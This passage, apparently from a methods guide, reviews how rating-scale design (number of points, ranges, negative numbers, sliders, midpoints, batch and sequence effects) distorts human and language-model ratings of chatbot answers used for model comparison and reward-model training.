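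In these models, a rater's score depends on more than the answer being rated, but the other influences differ between models. If raters rely mainly on the previous item, the order of the items is the greater risk. If they rely on remembered ends of the range, clear examples of very good and very bad answers should make their scores more consistent.

### From tones to chairs and crimes

Prices offer a test closer to ordinary judgment. No single physical property sets a chair's price, but the price is known, so researchers can compare each estimate with the real price. In their first experiment, Matthews and Stewart showed 25 staff and students pictures of 100 Ikea chairs, which cost between £6.49 and £489. Each person typed a price estimate for every chair.

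On average, people overestimated the prices of cheap chairs and underestimated those of expensive ones, and the curve of estimated price against true price grew flatter at high prices. The average slope of log estimated price against log true price was 0.51, with the effects of the previous chair held constant. At that slope, doubling a chair's true price raises the estimate by a factor of only about 1.4.

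The slope resembles one of Stevens's exponents but may have a different cause. Someone who does not know what a chair costs is sensible to guess near the typical price. This pulls estimates towards the middle even if the person's sense of value is undistorted.

Two further experiments by Matthews and Stewart, with women's shoes priced from £6 to £140, support this reading. Estimates were again biased towards the middle, but this time they rose in a straight line with the true price. An extra £10 on the true price raised the average estimate by about £4.30, or by about £6 in a separate group that saw the correct price after each guess. Feedback reduced the bias, which suggests that much of it came from not knowing the shop's prices rather than from a fixed curve in perception.

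Uncertain raters may also rate text closer to the middle of the scale. A pharmacist might give 90 to an answer that warns against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril and 10 to one that recommends the combination. A rater who suspects the first is better, but isn't sure, may give them 60 and 45. Training in the subject could widen that gap more than any change to the scale.

Many judgments, unlike prices, have no right answer. Kern and Bales (1980), in *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, asked criminology students how serious 20 juvenile offences were, from skipping school to murder. One group rated the offences on a category scale from 1 to 11. The other gave magnitude estimates, using any numbers they chose, with taking a car without permission fixed at 10. The two rank orders were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97. They differed most on the use of drugs other than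 marijuana, which ranked eighth on the category scale and thirteenth by magnitude estimate.

Kern and Bales excluded ten of the 172 students, including any who rated a smaller theft as worse than a larger one, which slightly favours agreement. Even so, the two formats produced almost the same order for a property that no instrument can measure. This does not show that the gaps were also the same size in both formats.

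### What can be tested when quality has no unit

Text quality has no physical measure, so researchers cannot calculate an exponent for it. They cannot work out the curve from ratings alone either, because many different spacings of quality fit the same scores, as with the codings of the five-point scale.

A designer can still check whether the steps on a rating scale are equal. Raters can be shown an answer rated 1 beside one rated 2, and an answer rated 4 beside one rated 5, and asked which improvement is larger. If most choose the second, one point covers a larger perceived improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The designer can also take two answers that the same raters gave a 5 and show them side by side. If the raters consistently prefer the same one, they can perceive a difference that their ratings didn't record.

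Researchers can also collect both ratings and magnitude estimates for the same answers and plot one against the other. If the plot bends, at least one of them is not proportional to quality, although the plot does not show which. Narens (1997) describes a stricter test of whether judged differences and judged ratios are arithmetically consistent. Suppose a rater finds answer B twice as good as C, and answer A four times as good as C. The gap between A and B should then seem twice as large as the gap between B and C. Marks's listener, who called three sounds 1, 2 and 3 but found the gaps unequal, would fail this test.

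Designers can also vary something they can count, for example by writing versions of one medical answer with zero, one, two, four and eight false statements, and plot the scores against the number of errors. If the score falls sharply at the first error and hardly at all between the fourth and the eighth, the ratings barely separate bad answers from worse ones. But the curve shows how scores respond to errors rather than to quality, and a reader who stops trusting an answer after four errors may rightly think that four more make little difference.

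### How compression can reverse a choice of policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's rule for answering prompts. Suppose we know the true value of each answer, in units we can add. Policy P gives a superb answer to one prompt and a nearly worthless answer to another, while policy Q gives a decent answer to both. Suppose also that raters report the square root of the true value, which is roughly the relation Marks found between interval and ratio scales of loudness.

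| | First prompt | Second prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, true value | 81 | 1 | 41 |
| Q, true value | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| P, rating | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Q, rating | 6 | 6 | 6 |

P leads Q by 41 to 36 in true value, but Q leads P by 6 to 5 in ratings. Counting wins gives a tie, since each policy has the better answer to one prompt. The raters made no mistakes in ordering the answers to each prompt. A curve weaker than a square root can also cause this reversal, since any exponent below about 0.82 makes Q look better with these values.

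The example assumes that the goal is to maximise mean true value. A developer who would give up some brilliance to avoid a worthless answer may prefer Q. That developer would do better to decide how much to penalise bad answers and build this into the objective than to rely on compressed ratings, which also penalise unevenness but by an amount that depends on how the raters happen to use the scale.

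The pull towards the middle has a milder effect if it is linear, as it was for the shoes. Suppose raters halve every answer's distance from 40. P's answers then score 60.5 and 20.5, and both of Q's score 38. P's average is still higher, at 40.5 to Q's 38, but its lead has shrunk from 5 points to 2.5. This weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drift, but the order of the policies does not change as long as the pull is the same on every prompt.

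Even strong compression of the ratings does no harm in best-of-N sampling, which needs only the order of the answers to one prompt, and compression preserves that order. Compression matters when a change improves a model's answers to some prompts and worsens its answers to others, as when a bolder style improves its stories but spoils its medical advice. It also matters when a risky way of answering a single prompt sometimes produces an excellent answer and sometimes fails.

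If developers knew that raters took square roots, they could recover the true values by squaring each score before averaging. Squaring the averages instead would not work, as it gives P 25 and Q 36. A correction based on a wrong guess about the curve can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the ratings are already proportional to value, and one policy earns 50 and 1 while another earns 30 and 30. The second is better on average, 30 to 25.5, but squaring each score before averaging puts the first ahead, 1,250.5 to 900.

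## Choosing the points, range and labels of a rating scale

Developers rarely know a rater's response curve well enough to correct for it afterwards, so it is safer to start with a scale that loses little information. They have to choose the number of points, the numbers and words that label them, and the control raters use to enter their ratings. They can usually catch a bad choice by running a pilot.

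### How many points

A rating scale needs enough points for raters to give different scores to answers they can tell apart, but not so many that they must guess at distinctions they cannot make. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* cites a review by Cox, who considered two or three points too few and saw no benefit in more than nine.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people to rate the service in a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the first and second scores was 0.86 to 0.89 for two to four points, peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine points, and fell to 0.90 for the 0-to-100 scale. The fall may come from the layout, because people circled a printed number on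 the shorter scales but wrote their own on the 0-to-100 scale.

In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave 3,434 Taiwanese schoolchildren a questionnaire on career interests in ten formats. Averaged over six types of interest, reliability (the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error) was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It hardly changed from there up to 20 points, but reached 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 on a continuous line. Yang and colleagues estimate that the gains slow down at seven to eight points. They suspect that some earlier studies found no benefit from continuous scales because researchers grouped the answers into categories before analysing them.

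Reliability can also rise without better measurement, because someone who always picks the ends of a scale does so consistently, whatever the question. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that such habits account for up to 25% of the variation in scores, and a finding that they matter more on a six-point scale than on a four-point one. Both experiments also measured differences between people's opinions, not differences between outputs that many people rate.

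Seven to nine points is still a reasonable default. Raters can get some use out of a point even if they sometimes confuse it with its neighbour, so a scale can usefully have more than the four or five points that the two-bit limit on identifying tones would suggest. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, longer questionnaires needed fewer points to come close to their maximum reliability. Similarly, five points may be enough to compare two models on a thousand answers each. A reward model benefits more from a finer scale because it learns from single answers with only a few ratings each.

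If a scale has too few points, most scores fall on one or two of them, and raters consistently prefer one of two answers that received the same score. If it has too many, some points go unused. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires in which researchers typically had to merge two or more options when a question had more than six.

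Before removing an unused point from a scale, the designer should check which raters left it unused. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a person and a language model sorted fifty cases under five labels, and the model never used two of the labels. Two human annotators used four and five labels on the same task, so the model's unused labels were due to the model and not the cases. Replacing the model with a second person raised agreement (kappa) from 0.42 to 0.54.

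### When nearly every answer gets top marks

Adding points to a scale does not help if raters give almost everything the top score. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) notes that its self-reported ratings lean towards "satisfied", which reduces their variance and weakens their correlations with other measures. When raters score two strong models, this ceiling can hide most of the difference between them.

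Suppose raters could sort answers into seven equally spaced levels of quality, but the scale stops at 5, so answers at levels 5, 6 and 7 all get a 5. Each model answers 100 prompts.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Mean level | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 26 | 45 | 25 | 5.91 | 4.96 |
| Model B | 6 | 47 | 37 | 10 | 5.51 | 4.94 |

The true gap is 0.40, but the measured gap is 0.02. The scores also vary less, which makes small gaps easier to detect, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 31 answers per model with the full seven levels, compared with about 950 on the five-point scale.

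The ceiling can even reverse the models' order, because the five-point scale shows only how often each model falls short of a 5. If three of model A's answers dropped from level 5 to level 4, its mean level would be 5.88, still higher than model B's, but its mean rating would fall to 4.93, just below model B's. These ratings would also give a reward model no training signal for scoring a level 7 answer above a level 5 one.

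Stretching the scale from five points to ten may not help separate strong answers if the top label is still "very good", since raters can give them all tens. The designer can instead reserve the top point for something rare, such as an answer that an expert could not improve, or choose harder prompts. According to range-frequency theory, raters fit their scores to the mix of items they see, so removing weak answers from the batch should also spread out the scores of the strong ones.

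### Zero to 5, 10 or 100

If raters may use fractions, a range of 0 to 5 allows as many distinctions as one of 0 to 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) could therefore test the effect of the numbers alone in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on these two ranges and a third. The items came from six benchmarks, including one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. The students used each range in a separate session, about a week or more apart.

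Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. For the average of all twelve students' scores, it was 0.957 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.941 on 0 to 10 and 0.953 on 0 to 100. Averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals. If v is the variance between items and e is the variance from raters and noise, the correlation for an average of k raters is v/(v + e/k). By this formula, the correlations for a single student would be only about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63.

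No range was best for every task. For chatbot answers, the students' agreement was highest on 0 to 5 (0.899, against 0.862 on 0 to 100), but for summaries it was highest on 0 to 100 (0.963, against 0.930 on 0 to 5). With 25 items per benchmark, chance could produce differences of this size. These figures measure agreement between students using the same range. Li and colleagues tested only the models for whether scores stay the same from one range to another. The models were nearly consistent on moral choices (0.96) but less so on chatbot answers (0.74).

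The main result, that 0 to 5 works best, is about agreement between people and models. The correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. For chatbot answers alone, agreement was highest on 0 to 10. A developer who wants a model to reproduce human scores should therefore test the range on their own task. For human raters alone, the experiment gives no strong reason to prefer any of the three ranges.

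The range matters more when it changes how people round. A rater who uses only multiples of ten on a scale from 0 to 100 is using eleven points, and the scores pile up at values such as 50, 60 and 70. This heaping does little harm if all raters round the same way, but a rater who rounds to tens and one who rounds to fives will give different scores to answers they judge alike. According to YouGov, people who type a number into a box are more likely to choose one ending in 0 or 5 than people who use a slider.

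### Should the numbers go below zero?

Negative numbers can change what the ends of a scale mean. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, in *Rating Scales*, asked German adults how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The midpoint or lower was chosen by 34% when the numbers ran from 0 to 10, but by only 13% when they ran from −5 to +5. A 0 at the bottom of the scale suggests an absence of success, whereas a −5 suggests outright failure, which fewer people will report.

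A scale with negative numbers suits a question with two opposite ends, such as whether a medical answer would leave the user better or worse off. For a quality that can be absent but has no opposite, such as the number of useful details, the scale should start at zero. If a pilot includes answers known to be bad and hardly any of them get a negative score, raters may be reading the lower half of the scale as more extreme than the designer intended.

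Such changes affect language models' scores too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, included or excluded negative numbers, and allowed fractions or only whole numbers. The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1, divided that range into low, middle and high thirds, and compared scales that differed in only one respect.

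| What changed | Average change in a text's score | Texts that moved to another third |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions or whole numbers | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Negative numbers or none | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. On scales that allowed fractions, the models put about half the comments in the top third when the scale included negative numbers, but only 12% to 22% when it did not. They seem to have treated zero as "not toxic" even where it was the midpoint, although the instructions defined the lowest score as "not toxic". Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference to stability, and letting the models reason for longer helped only slightly.

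Some of the change comes from rounding. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to 0, 0.5 or 1 moves them by 0.125 on average and puts one in six into a different third of the range. On three-point scales, switching between fractions and whole numbers moved the models' scores by 0.146, so a perfectly consistent rater's scores might have moved almost as much. But on 21-point scales, where rounding explains only about 0.01, the models' scores still moved by 0.078. Random variation between runs may explain part of the rest.

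The warning about negative numbers also applies to people, because Schwarz and colleagues found a shift in the same direction with human respondents. Jo and colleagues also cite a survey experiment in which relabelling a scale of 1 to 7 as −3 to +3 pushed answers upwards. The figures of 0.10 and 20% do not carry over, because people score items in a series, remember earlier ones and get tired, any of which could make them more or less sensitive to the scale than a model. Written criteria failed to steady a model, but training might still steady a person, who can discuss examples and ask questions.

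### Words on every point or only at the ends

Labeling every point clarifies what a 3 is supposed to mean. But *Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points* points out that people differ in how they understand phrases such as "somewhat favor", whereas numbers at least suggest equal steps.

*Pick a Number Between 0 and 100* (2022) compared common ways of labelling a 0–100 scale and found that answers followed a normal distribution only when the labels were at the two ends. This is a weak argument for end labels, since the qualities being judged may not be normally distributed, but it does show that labels affect where people put their answers. If scores on a long scale cluster at the labelled points, raters are probably choosing among the labels and ignoring the numbers in between.

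The most useful labels for model outputs describe something raters can check. "No errors, but leaves out a warning the user needs" is less open to interpretation than "fairly good". Such labels probably won't be equally spaced, so they suit a developer who wants to filter out answers below a certain standard. If the developer plans to average the scores, a numbered scale with clear descriptions at the ends makes it easier to defend the assumption that the steps are equal.

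### Slider or buttons

A slider offers finer distinctions than buttons, but dragging the handle affects the answer. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 22,722 people. In the first, both controls offered the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and started at 0, which was not a valid answer. The average answer was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons. When the handle started on the right, answers shifted to the right instead. The bias disappeared when people clicked on their answer rather than dragging the handle to it. Brucks and Levav think people consider each option as they drag past it, which makes them more likely to stop early.

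The effect is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations across the experiments, and it cancels out if every model's answers are rated with the same slider. Still, hiding the handle until the rater clicks on the line has no downside. It also prevents an untouched slider from counting as a score, which probably caused the spike at 50 in PRISM.

Tick marks also cause heaping. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, collected 250,000 responses from 2,000 people. In one task, people rated how black 50 evenly spaced shades of grey were. Tick marks and labels along the slider considerably changed where the responses fell. A plain line is therefore better for a continuous scale, while five buttons would work as well as a slider if people are meant to choose among five marks.

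Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared such controls in *Baby Bear*. Crowdworkers used seven buttons, a slider, or a blank line they could click on to judge how positive or negative 100 Amazon reviews were, with ten judgments per review in each format. Half of the formats had a single scale from negative to positive, and the rest had separate scales for positive and negative feelings. The table gives the correlation between the average judgment and the reviewer's own star rating, and the intraclass correlation for a single worker.

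| Control | Stars, one scale | Stars, two scales | Agreement, one scale | Agreement, two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven buttons | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Slider | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Blank line | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Splitting the scale in two took longer and generally made the results worse, although it made almost no difference for the blank line. The slider performed as well as the buttons and was the fastest format overall. Workers agreed less when using the blank line, but their scores correlated with the star ratings almost as well. The higher agreement with the slider may be partly artificial, since a pull towards the handle's starting point would bring workers' scores closer together.

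Han and colleagues also built a ranking from repeated best-worst choices. Workers saw four reviews and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two stayed on screen for comparison while the workers judged the remaining reviews two at a time, which sorted the whole set into an upper, a middle and a lower group. Repeating the process within each group gave nine groups and then 27. With only one rating per review, the slider's scores came closest to this ranking. Each round goes through the whole set again, so three rounds cost three times as much as one. Han and colleagues conclude that a slider gives similar results for much less money.

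That conclusion is sound for reviews, where the writer usually makes the verdict clear, but it is less certain for chatbot answers. When Han and colleagues had raters score replies in a conversation with the slider, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3. They did not build a best-worst ranking of those replies, so their results do not show whether comparisons would have done better.

### A midpoint or none

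Cox advised using an odd number of points whenever a neutral position makes sense. A scale from too short to too long needs a midpoint, because without one a rater who finds an answer's length right has to mark it as wrong. The middle of a scale from useless to excellent isn't neutral, since it is just another level of quality.

A midpoint is ambiguous because people use it for several different things. Jo and colleagues told their models to give the middle score for political leaning if the evidence was absent, balanced, mixed or unclear. Under this rule, a weather report and a fierce debate between two parties would get the same score. Human raters may also choose the middle when they don't understand the answer or want to finish quickly. A separate "cannot judge" button removes some of these cases.

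The wording of a scale's end labels also matters. *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* describes an experiment that compared "not given any more power" with "given much less power" as the label for the lower end. The second wording raised the share of responses at the midpoint by about 10%, whether or not the scale had negative numbers. If a pilot shows a spike in the middle, the designer should check response times and whether the same answers get the middle score again on a retest. Quick responses that change on a retest suggest that raters are avoiding the question.

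### What averaging takes for granted

A rating scale scores individual answers, and developers usually average those scores to decide which model is better. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examine when this average reflects what raters prefer. They treat a model as a lottery whose prizes are texts. Ranking models by average rating then assumes that raters prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, where utility corresponds to latent quality. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that raters will do so if their preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Averaging ratings from several people on a scale with a few points adds three more assumptions.

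| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Equal steps: each point adds the same amount of quality | A rater sees a larger improvement from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 3 |
| Harmless rounding: whole points do not favour one model | One model's texts fall just above the boundaries between points |
| Completeness: the rater prefers one model or finds them equal | The rater has read five stories from each and cannot judge the rest |
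| Transitivity: preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | A rater prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity |
| Continuity: some mix of the best and worst models is as good as the middle one | A hospital refuses any mix that includes fatal advice, however rarely |
| Independence: mixing the same extra outputs into both models does not change the preference | The extra outputs are so offensive that both models become unusable |
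| Shared ends: raters agree on the best and worst outputs and score them alike | One rater gives scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100 |

Rounding can reverse a preference even if the scale's steps are equal. Suppose a rater rounds quality up to the next whole number. Model X writes two texts with a quality of 3.1, and both get a 4. Model Y writes one text at 2.9, which gets a 3, and one at 3.9, which gets a 4. Model Y has the higher average quality, 3.4 to 3.1, but model X has the higher average rating, 4 to 3.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen only when the true gap is smaller than one point. Gaps this small are common when developers compare a new model with a slightly older one. A finer scale reduces the problem, since the rounding error cannot exceed one step.

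The objection about shared ends depends on which answers each rater scores. If both raters in the table score both models, the difference in their levels cancels out, but it distorts the comparison when each rater sees a different selection of answers. A difference in spread is worse because, even when both raters score everything, one who uses the whole range from 0 to 100 has ten times the influence of one who uses only ten points of it.

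Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales with examples of a perfect and a worthless output, so that raters agree on what the ends of the scale mean. They would average ratings only where no single output could make a model unusable. This approach can work for translation, where a correct version exists, but a story has no single best version. For tasks like story writing, they propose system-level probabilistic assessment, in which each rater reads several outputs from both models and estimates the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one model is better. The researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Each rater decides how much one terrible story should count against several good ones.

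Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the new method with 90 crowdworkers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They expected the workers to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to find human stories and the largest model's equally good. The new method produced all five expected results, while average ratings on a five-point scale produced only two.

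This result is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The larger model had the higher average rating in all three comparisons of size, by 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, but only the first gap was statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the tests were strong enough, because they calculate that such tests would almost always detect gaps of this size. But that cannot be true of the two gaps that the same tests did not find significant. Raters also scored human stories lower than the largest model's. The researchers count this as an error because people in earlier work could not tell whether a person or the model had written a text, but a reader can prefer one story to another without knowing who wrote it.

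The method suits a developer choosing between two finished models. However, it gives only the probability that one model is better, not by how much, and it needs many raters because each contributes a single overall estimate. It also does not score individual answers, so it cannot supply the data for a reward model.

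## Controlling the influence of other items and of anchors

Even on a well-chosen scale, a rater's score for an answer can change with the other answers in the batch, the answer just before it, and any number or example in the instructions. Psychologists call these changes context effects. They are easier to limit than compression because the designer decides what raters see and in what order.

### How the rest of the batch changes a rating

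The best-known account of these effects is range-frequency theory, developed by the psychologist Allen Parducci. According to Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, people compromise between two ways of rating a set of items. One is to place each item by its distance from the worst and best items in the set. The other is to place it by its rank, which spreads the items evenly over the scale. The result is

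J = wR + (1 − w)F

where R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best, and F is its percentile rank, counted here as the share of the other items that are worse. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. J also runs from 0 to 1, so on a scale from 1 to 7 the rating is 1 + 6J.

Suppose w is 0.5. In January, a rater sees an answer with a latent quality of 50 alongside answers of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 100. The answer is halfway up the range, so R is 0.5. Four of the five other answers are worse, so F is 0.8. This makes J 0.65 and the rating 4.9. By June the models have improved, and the same answer appears alongside answers of 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100. R is still 0.5, but F is only 0.2, so J falls to 0.35 and the rating to 3.1.

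The answer of quality 70 in the June batch gets a rating of 4.3, lower than the answer of quality 50 got in January. A developer who pools the two batches would train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. If every answer improves by the same amount, R and F do not change, so the average rating stays flat while the models get better.

Parducci showed something similar with small sums of money. People turned over cards to win a few cents at a time and rated how satisfying each win was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents on average, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w at 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5. It also predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30 cents would lower the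 mean rating to 4.0, because all the other wins would look smaller. Adding one much better model to a batch could lower the ratings of all the others in the same way.

Parducci collected ten comparisons, covering squares, dots, sweetened drinks, numbers, money and faces. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when most of the other items were high. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the length of the scale, with a median of about 20%, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The drop of 1.8 points in the example above is large but plausible.

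A finer scale reduces the effect of other items only in some cases. Parducci found that the effect shrinks as the number of categories grows, but increases with the number of distinct items. With five distinct items on a 100-point scale, it was small. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, used 11 distinct items and still found a large effect on a 100-point scale. Nearly every chatbot answer is distinct, so switching from buttons to a slider probably won't remove the effect.

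Speech researchers study a similar effect in tests of AI systems. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) describes how listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, however wide or narrow the range of quality, and examines this in a series of listening tests with progressively narrower ranges. If chatbot raters do the same, some answers will get low scores even when every answer in the batch is strong. But raters may also remember other chatbots, which could make their ratings steadier than the formula predicts.

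The formula is an approximation in other ways too. Masin and Busetto report an effect in ratings with two fixed end examples that neither Parducci's theory nor its main rivals can predict. The theory is safer for predicting whether a change of batch will raise or lower scores than for predicting by how much.

### Does the context change the impression or only the score?

A strong batch can make an average answer seem worse to the rater, or it can change only the response function, so that the rater gives the same impression a lower number. The second case is less serious, because other formats may still recover the impression.

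Mellers and Birnbaum tested how the other items in a set affect judgments, using squares containing different numbers of black dots. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared in every set. Some people saw them with five light patterns and others with five dark ones. In the first experiment, 883 students judged how dark each pattern was, either on a category scale or by magnitude estimation. The added patterns shifted both kinds of judgment. The step from 12 to 18 dots produced a larger difference in ratings than the step from 60 to 90 when the added patterns were light, and a smaller difference when they were dark.

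In the second experiment, another 80 students compared the patterns in pairs and judged the difference or the ratio in darkness. If the context had changed how dark the patterns looked, the order of these differences should have reversed as well. The order stayed nearly the same in both sets. The darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum calculated from the comparisons were also almost identical, so the context had changed the numbers people chose but not how dark the patterns looked to them.

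A third experiment limits this conclusion. When 157 students compared the darkness of dots with the size of circles, the calculated darkness values did depend on which other dot patterns they saw. Mellers and Birnbaum think that people first judge where each item stands among others of its kind, and then compare the two standings. By analogy, the rest of the batch should have little effect on a comparison of two answers to the same medical question, but it may affect a comparison of a medical answer with a poem. This is only a reasonable guess, because dots are much simpler than texts and all the patterns were on one sheet.

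The experiments also show why scores from different batches are hard to compare. One group rated a pattern of 27 dots higher than another group rated a pattern of 40 dots, although people in every group judged the 40 dots to be darker. Similarly, in the formula above, a better answer always gets a higher J than a worse answer in the same batch. A developer who has already collected ratings in separate batches can therefore rank the answers within each batch without assuming that a 5 from January equals a 5 from June.

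### The pull of the previous answer

The order of the items matters as well as the mix. In a sequence effect, the item or response immediately before changes the current score. Matthews and Stewart's experiment on the prices of chairs, described above, was designed to measure this. For each person, Matthews and Stewart fitted the equation

Jₙ = γ + α₀Pₙ + α₁Pₙ₋₁ + β₁Jₙ₋₁ + ε

where Jₙ is the estimate for the current chair, Pₙ is its true price, Pₙ₋₁ and Jₙ₋₁ are the true price and the estimate for the previous chair, γ is a constant and ε is random error. All prices are logarithms.

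The average of β₁ was 0.163, so people's estimates moved towards the number they had just given. Doubling the previous estimate raised the current one by about 12%. The average of α₁ was −0.034, so estimates moved slightly away from the previous chair's true price. Doubling that price lowered the current estimate by about 2% if the previous estimate stayed the same. β₁ was positive for 23 of the 25 people, and α₁ was negative for 19. Experiments with tones and lights usually give the same pattern.

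The two effects partly cancel, because a more expensive chair also gets a higher estimate. When the coefficients are combined, a chair that follows one twice as expensive gets an estimate about 3.5% higher. The previous trial explained 3.7% of the variance in estimates, and the chair two trials back had no reliable effect.

Correcting people after each guess changes the sequence effect but does not remove it. In the experiments with shoes, the previous trial explained 3.9% of the variance without feedback and 3.6% with it. People who saw the correct price relied less on their own last estimate but were pulled towards the last true price. If a designer gives raters feedback on training items during the real task, the item straight after each correction should therefore be a filler whose rating is not counted.

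#### Translation scores and the danger of a fixed order

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports a similar pull in ratings of text. Crowdworkers had scored Spanish-to-English machine translations on a 100-point slider. The translations came in 12 sets of 100, and at least 15 workers scored each set in the same order. To put the scores on a common scale, Mathur and colleagues subtracted each worker's mean and divided by that worker's standard deviation.

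They then grouped the translations by the score of the preceding one. In individual workers' scores, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. If a worker's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 3.6 points. Averaging 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the same preceding translation, which pushed their scores in the same direction. If every worker had seen a different order, averaging 15 of them would have cut the typical size of the error by a factor of almost four.

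Another analysis by Mathur and colleagues seems to show a much weaker effect. They predicted each score from the worker's previous score and the average score for the current translation. The coefficient on the previous score was 0.030 for the best workers. The means of the top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so this coefficient implies a gap of only about 0.07. But the coefficient is probably too low. The average for the current translation came from workers who had all seen the same translation before it, so controlling for this average also removed the part of the effect that the workers shared. The gaps of 0.18 and 0.12 may instead be too large, because they do not control for quality. With only 12 orders, the translations that followed good ones may have been slightly better by chance.

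Mathur and colleagues also split the best workers' scores by position in the set. The coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last third, which suggests that people rely less on the previous item as they get used to the scale. For workers who failed quality checks, the coefficient was 0.192 and did not fall over time.

For yes-or-no labels, the effect was reversed. Among the more accurate workers deciding which of two events came first, having just answered "yes" lowered the odds of another "yes" by 43%. They may have expected the answers to alternate, or each item may have looked different in contrast to the last. In an interview, a rater on the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* described this kind of contrast, saying that after several subjective texts in a row, they felt drawn to look for signs of objectivity in the next one.

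Sequence effects hardly matter when comparing two models' average scores over many answers shown in random order, because one model's answers follow good or bad answers about as often as the other's do. They matter more when training a reward model, which learns from the scores of individual answers. They would also matter if the interface always showed model A's answer to a prompt just before model B's, since B's score would then depend on A's every time.

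#### Early and late items

The first items in a batch pose another problem, because the rater does not yet know how good the rest will be. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) shows that cautious scores at the start can be a sensible response. Suppose a rater with no prior knowledge wants to guess where an answer will rank in the whole batch, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answer ranks r-th from the bottom among the t answers so far, the best guess is r/(t + 1). The first answer therefore gets 0.5 however good or bad it is, while the tenth gets 0.91 if it is the best so far and 0.09 if it is the worst.

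Wang and Pananjady point out that random ordering does not help the contestants in a single competition, where all the judges see the same order. They developed a correction for such cases that rebuilds the ranking from each item's score and position. In their simulations and crowdsourcing data, it often ranked items more accurately than the raw scores did. Researchers collecting ratings of chatbot answers can usually give each rater a different order, which is simpler and needs no model of the raters' behaviour.

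Standards may also drift over a long batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 3,000 tweets that 908 people had labelled in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hateful" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Fatigue, boredom or changing standards could explain this, but Beck and colleagues cannot tell which, because all 15 labellers of a batch saw the tweets in the same order. The fixed order also makes the drift itself less certain, since some of it could be due to milder tweets happening to come later. The published margins of error may understate this uncertainty, because they match those for 44,550 independent labels, while the 15 labels for each tweet share the same text and position.

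### When does a reference become an anchor?

Ratings also shift towards numbers and examples shown beforehand, an effect called anchoring bias. A reference item is an example that the designer shows with a fixed score to give all raters the same point on the scale. A reference item can also cause anchoring bias.

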